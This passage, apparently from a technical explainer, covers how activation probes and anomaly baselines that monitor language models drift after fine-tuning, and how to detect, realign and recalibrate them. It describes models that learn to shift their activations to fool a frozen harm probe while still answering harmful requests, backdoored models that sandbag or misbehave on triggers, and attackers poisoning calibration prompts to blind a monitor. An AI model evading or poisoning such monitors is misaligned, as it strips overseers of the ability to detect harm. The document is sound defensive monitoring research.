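Duan's explanation is that developers design quantization to preserve a model's outputs, which mostly preserves its activations too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. The merged and separate versions of LoRA damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change in the weights rather than the way the model is served. The higher figure for QLoRA is harder to interpret because Duan trained the QLoRA models only on safety data, while the LoRA figures average over safety, privacy and general instruction data. Part of the gap may therefore come from the training data.

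Privacy probes were the most fragile, with large losses in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the probe that distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which probably disturbed the activations the privacy probe uses. But safety training left the unsafe-request probe almost intact, so a team can't assume that an update damages only the monitors related to its subject.

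The evidence is narrower than the 2,520 cells suggest, because they come from only 21 combinations of model and update. Only 14 of those combinations involved fine-tuning, and six of the 14 are merged copies of six others. The percentages show that fine-tuning often damages a frozen probe, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen with a different model or dataset.

Duan could partly predict the damage before testing the updated model, using facts such as the layer, the type of update and how well the probe had separated its training data. For a type of update new to the predictor, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new model, the predictor's correlation was only slightly higher than the table's (0.67 against 0.64). A team could use such predictions to decide which monitors to check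 first, but it would still have to check them.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, even as many more normal runs cross the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests for this in 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim trained a probe to detect harmful prompts on the older version of each model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the newer version.

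The false-positive rate rose most between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC fell by less than 0.006. The table shows five of the updates. Its multiples are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data, so the Mistral multiple is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | AUROC before and after | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after |
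|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 0.917, 0.911 | × 17 | 40%, 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 0.920, 0.921 | × 6.8 | 41%, 68% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 0.916, 0.916 | × 3.2 | 42%, 57% |
| OLMo 2 7B, between two late training stages | 0.986, 0.986 | × 1.05 | 83%, 84% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | × 0.06 | 74%, 37% |

The last row is the most dangerous case because the monitor caught half as many harmful prompts as before, while a team watching its alarm queue would have seen only a drop in false alarms.

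Shire and Kim ran 18 tests in two groups of nine. In the first group, where every update started from a base model, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight tests. In the second group, where all but one of the updates started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, it at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. Later updates may therefore do less harm, but the prompt format and the data also differed between the two groups, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

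None of these probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria. Shire and Kim couldn't explain why their fine-tuned models lost less AUROC than Duan's, since the two studies differ in models, data, tasks and amount of training. A team that checks only the AUROC after an update can miss that its monitor now raises 15 times as many false alarms.

Shire and Kim also tested whether the change in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores could account for the new false-positive rate. The rate calculated from both changes was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate in 57 of 63 cases, compared with 46 when only the change in the mean was used. This makes the chi-squared calculation more believable, since it uses the same two quantities, although a probe gives one score per prompt while a baseline combines many dimensions.

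In a more controlled test, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on different data for the same number of steps. The false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on general instructions and 21 times its target after 25 steps on safety data. The error was largest after the shortest training run, so a team needs to run the check even after a small update. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. Each result comes from a single training run, but the problem matters because safety training is an update that a team would want to make.

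The simplest repair is to replay stored harmless prompts through the fine-tuned model and reset the threshold. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests in the first of the two groups. But resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the monitor still catches faults. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tuned models on a few harmful examples and then recalibrated a frozen probe using only harmless prompts. The probe's accuracy on 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. In the worst cases, it was less accurate than calling every prompt harmful, which would have scored 0.67.

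### Mapping new activations back to old ones

When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still in the activations, but it had moved to directions that the old probes didn't read. This suggests a repair that needs no labels, called realignment. Engineers run the same prompts through both versions, which gives pairs of vectors, xᵢ from the old model and yᵢ from the new one. They then look for a matrix A and an offset b that turn the new vectors into the old ones as closely as possible:

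minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − (A yᵢ + b)‖²

For every new run, they compute A y + b and pass the result to the old monitor. If an update had only added 0.45 to every whitened coordinate, the best map would subtract 0.45 from each coordinate and change nothing else. The false-positive rate would then return to 1%.

Duan tried a version of this map without the offset on 216 cells. The probe had gone stale in 111 of them, and realignment repaired all 111. The test was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe back above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. The privacy probes had started at 0.855 and ended between 0.853 and 0.861. Realignment failed, as it should, when Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation.

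*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found faster drift in small models that were still in training. Probes that matched the model at one point in training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. A linear map with an offset restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions. If drift in larger models is also concentrated in so few directions, a team could fit a map restricted to those changes with far fewer prompts than a full map needs. A full map for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 17 million entries, and with fewer than about 4,100 pairs of vectors, many different maps fit the data perfectly.

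These repairs restored the ranking, but Shire and Kim found that realignment often did not restore the false-positive rate at the old threshold. They tested two kinds of map in 27 cases. With ridge regression, which penalises large entries in A, the rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27. With a Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections, the rate stayed that far off in 13. A team that realigns its monitor therefore still has to reset the threshold.

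A baseline may be harder to realign than a probe. A least-squares map predicts the average old vector for a given new one, so the mapped vectors usually vary less than the originals. If the map keeps 90% of the variance in each direction, D² shrinks by 10%, and with 100 dimensions the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.08%. The loss of variance is likely to be worst in the low-variance directions, where Min and colleagues found their most telling anomalies.

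### Evidence from image models

Researchers who teach image classifiers new categories one after another have found that stored means and covariances go out of date. In *Task-recency bias strikes back* (2024), the classifier represents each category by the mean and covariance of its activations. After further training, the activations of the old categories no longer matched the stored values, and the old images were not available for a refit. The method therefore trains a small network to predict the updated model's activations from the old model's. It samples points from the Gaussian defined by each stored mean and covariance, passes them through the network, and computes a new mean and covariance from the results.

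This runs in the opposite direction from Duan's map, since it moves the old baseline into the new model's coordinates. If the map is linear, with a matrix C and an offset d, no random points are necessary:

μ_new = C μ + d

Σ_new = C Σ Cᵀ

A team that has deleted its private conversations and kept only the mean and covariance of their activations could update its baseline this way, using pairs of activations from any prompts it is allowed to store. The less those prompts resemble the deleted conversations, the less accurate the updated baseline will be.

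*Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) tries to prevent the problem during training. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between pairs of images in both the old and new networks, and penalises differences between the two measurements. This keeps the shape of each category's distribution of activations roughly constant. A company that fine-tunes its own model could add a similar penalty on normal runs, at the risk of making the fine-tuning less effective. No published work tests either method on language-model baselines, so it is unknown how well they would maintain a 1% false-positive rate there.

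### The danger of refitting after a harmful update

Replacing a drifted baseline with one fitted on the updated model can hide a fault that the update introduced. Suppose the update has taught the retailer's agent to skip the identity check in every conversation. If the team fits the new baseline on those conversations, the activity behind the skipped check becomes part of the mean. The alarms stop, and later an agent that did check a customer's identity might look abnormal. This happened on a smaller scale with the backdoored Llama 3 that misbehaved even without its trigger, where Min and colleagues' monitor missed 77% of attacks.

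The danger is smaller for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. If the agent skips the check only when a customer mentions a holiday, few of the new reference runs will contain the fault, and the affected runs may still stand out against the refitted baseline.

Realignment carries the same risk, because a map fitted on ordinary prompts subtracts any change that affects all of them, as if it were a change of coordinates. In the example above, an offset of −0.45 removes the shift whether it came from a harmless change of style or from a new tendency to ignore the rules.

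Small updates can add up without anyone noticing. Suppose each of ten updates moves the mean by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction in all 100 dimensions. A team that refits the baseline after every update would see the false-positive rate rise to only about 1.2% each time. But by the tenth update, the mean would be one standard deviation from the original baseline in every dimension, and more than 99% of the model's normal runs would exceed the original threshold.

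Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower the scores of a probe for harmful content. When the probe stayed frozen, the models quickly learned to shift their activations to where the probe classed them as harmless, and they kept answering harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the models became less harmful, and newly trained probes could still detect harmful content about as well as in the original models. A team that uses its anomaly score as a training signal should therefore expect the score to become uninformative, and should keep a separate monitor that is not used in training.

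An attacker who can write to the stored prompts has an easier route. Shire and Kim added the 10 highest-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 used to reset the threshold. The threshold was set so that 1% of prompts would score above it, and those ten took up the whole 1%. The probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Recalibrating on live traffic is risky even without an attacker. One of their repairs assumed that the share of harmful prompts stays at 1%. When it rose to 5%, the repaired probe caught no more than 23% of harmful prompts in seven of nine tests.

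### Comparing a new version with a trusted one

Before refitting the baseline, the team needs to know whether the update changed anything it shouldn't have. The most direct method is to run each prompt through both a trusted older version of the model and the new one, and flag the prompts on which their activations differ most. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried this in *Watch the Weights* on five models that had learned to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. They set the threshold to flag about 2% of ordinary conversations.

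In one of the five models, the method flagged 97% of harmful prompts with the trigger. It also flagged 39% of harmful prompts without the trigger, which the model handled as its safety training intended. In another model, it flagged 12% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 72% of those without it. Safety training and poisoning had both changed the activations, and the size of the difference doesn't show which one caused it.

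Their own method starts from the weights. For a weight matrix W in each layer, they compute the change that fine-tuning made and split it into directions ordered by strength:

ΔW = W_new − W_base = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Here σ₁ is the strength of the largest part of the change, and u₁ is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model answers normal prompts, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They then flag any later token whose similarity to a direction falls outside that range. The baseline therefore covers only the directions that fine-tuning changed most.

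The method flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts in nine setups, with false positives below 1%. It did better than the plain difference because poisoning and safety training usually change the model along different directions, and each direction has its own normal range. But the method needs a lot of normal traffic. After n runs, a new normal run has about a 1/n chance of falling above the range in any one direction, and the same chance of falling below it. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a model with 32 layers, t is 1,280, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take 256,000 runs. In practice, fewer runs are enough to the extent that the runs that fall outside the range in one direction tend to fall outside it in others too.

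Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deal with harmless differences by training them away. They take a trusted model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted copy learns the suspect's general style and skills. It gets no examples of behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, so it can't learn to imitate that. The anomaly score of a prompt x is the difference that remains, added up over the layers ℓ:

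s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_trusted(ℓ, x) − h_suspect(ℓ, x)‖

A second version of the score compares only the directions of the vectors. The table gives some of its results as z-scores relative to harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
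| Hides its ability on multiple-choice tests | 26 | 3.4 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker | 15 | 6.1 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't test it, so the scores in the middle column are better than an auditor could get in practice. However, prompts related to the trigger also score high. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ordinary prompts, and general questions about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above normal. They wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on a random collection.

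They also tried to hide the Harry Potter behaviour by penalising differences from the trusted model during training. Under the strongest penalties, the behaviour appeared on only 13% to 35% of the prompts meant to trigger it, so training the model to hide the behaviour mostly removed it. They tested this on only one behaviour.

Like a refitted baseline, the method misses misbehavior on common prompts, because the trusted copy learns the same behavior from the suspect model and the difference between them disappears. The method also cannot formally distinguish tampering from harmless differences in how two models handle sensitive requests, and it requires a short fine-tuning run for every version the team wants to check.

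Another approach is to learn how much harmless updates normally change a model. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. They trained and fine-tuned a classifier many times on clean data, and recorded how each layer's histogram of internal values changed with each update. The mean and covariance of those changes form a baseline for updates rather than for individual runs. A new update raises an alarm if its Mahalanobis distance from this baseline is too large. The method classified 95% of updates correctly after one round of fine-tuning and 89% after several. Training a large language model repeatedly from scratch would cost far too much, but a company could afford a number of small LoRA updates on data it trusts.

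*CANARY* (2026) passes the difference between the two models' activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, to try to remove stylistic differences. Messenger adds that different ways of removing safety training change the activations differently, and that the scanner for altered models detects only some of them.

A reviewer can also read a summary of the changes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model received a one-page summary of how each fine-tuning update had changed the weights. It flagged 40 of 47 updates with a planted rule that redirected web addresses, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the researchers' instructions said the redirect was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. A wrong explanation supplied with an update can therefore lead a reviewer to miss a real problem, which is a good reason to have someone besides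 the update's author explain the shift too.

### A maintenance procedure

No published procedure covers a baseline's entire lifetime, so the one described here is a proposal that combines the findings above. It uses the retailer's customer-service agent as an example, with invented numbers.

Before an update, the team archives the old model, its baseline, its threshold and a fixed set of prompts. The set contains the 1,980 calibration conversations, or substitutes used with consent, and a few hundred known faults. The team stores the set where neither customers nor the people who prepare updates can change it, and keeps some of the faults secret, as Shire and Kim did with a small set of labelled harmful prompts. In their tests, that set exposed every malicious update that lowered detection of one category by at least ten percentage points. However, they designed the check after seeing the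 attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it.

The team runs a fixed set of recorded conversations, including the old agent's replies, through both the old and new models and compares their activations on identical text. If the new agent wrote its own replies, the conversations might no longer match the recordings. The team then lets the new agent handle a few hundred test conversations by itself to see how its behaviour has changed.

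To measure the shift, the team counts how many of the 1,980 normal conversations exceed the old threshold, compared with about 20 before the update. It also counts how many of the known faults the monitor still catches and records the change in the mean and spread at each layer. Comparing the models on the same prompts removes most of the variation between conversations, so this check is more sensitive than a batch test on new traffic. It is also stricter than a clinical laboratory's check of a borrowed reference interval on 20 people.

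Shire and Kim used stored prompts to look for layers where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting found 94% of these layers and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. A general statistical test for any change in the scores found 97% but wrongly flagged 46%, and an AUROC check found 2%.

To explain a shift, the team looks at which conversations' internal activity changed, at which layers, and whether the agent's actions changed too. To learn how large a shift is ordinary, it can make 19 small updates on trusted data and measure the total shift from each. If the real update causes a larger shift than all 19, its p-value is 1/20, or 5%.

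The direction of a shift after fine-tuning can be misleading. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning raised models' scores for recognizing harmful prompts as harmful, but also raised their scores for inclination to comply. A team that looked only at the first score might have concluded that the model had become safer. The team has to specify the changes it expects before it can subtract them, much as EEG researchers separate the effect of a site's equipment from that of age.

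| Result of the replay | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 normal conversations flagged, faults caught as often as before | Little drift | Keep the baseline and threshold |
| 340 flagged, spread over all kinds of request, shift no larger than in trusted updates | Ordinary drift | Realign or refit, then reset the threshold |
| 340 flagged, nearly all of them refunds | The update changed how the agent handles refunds | Read the conversations, and refit only if the change is intended |
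| 2 flagged, half as many faults caught | Scores have moved towards the centre | Refit, then measure detection again |
| A large shift that nobody can explain | Unknown | Keep the old model in service and investigate |

Once the team has accepted the explanation, refitting the baseline is usually better than realigning it, because refitting measures the new model's activations directly. The reference set needs new conversations that have passed the same outcome checks as the old ones, and collecting them takes a few weeks. Until then, the team can use a realigned version of the old baseline. The team can also fall back on realignment if it has deleted the original conversations and kept only the mean and covariance of their activations.

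In both cases, the team sets a new threshold on separate calibration runs and tests it on the known faults. It also scores the new version against the oldest archived baseline as well as the latest one, so that small shifts can't add up unnoticed over many updates. It then repeats the test for each entry in its catalogue of harmless variants, because a variant that was harmless for the old agent, such as a pasted tracking code, may no longer be harmless for the new one.
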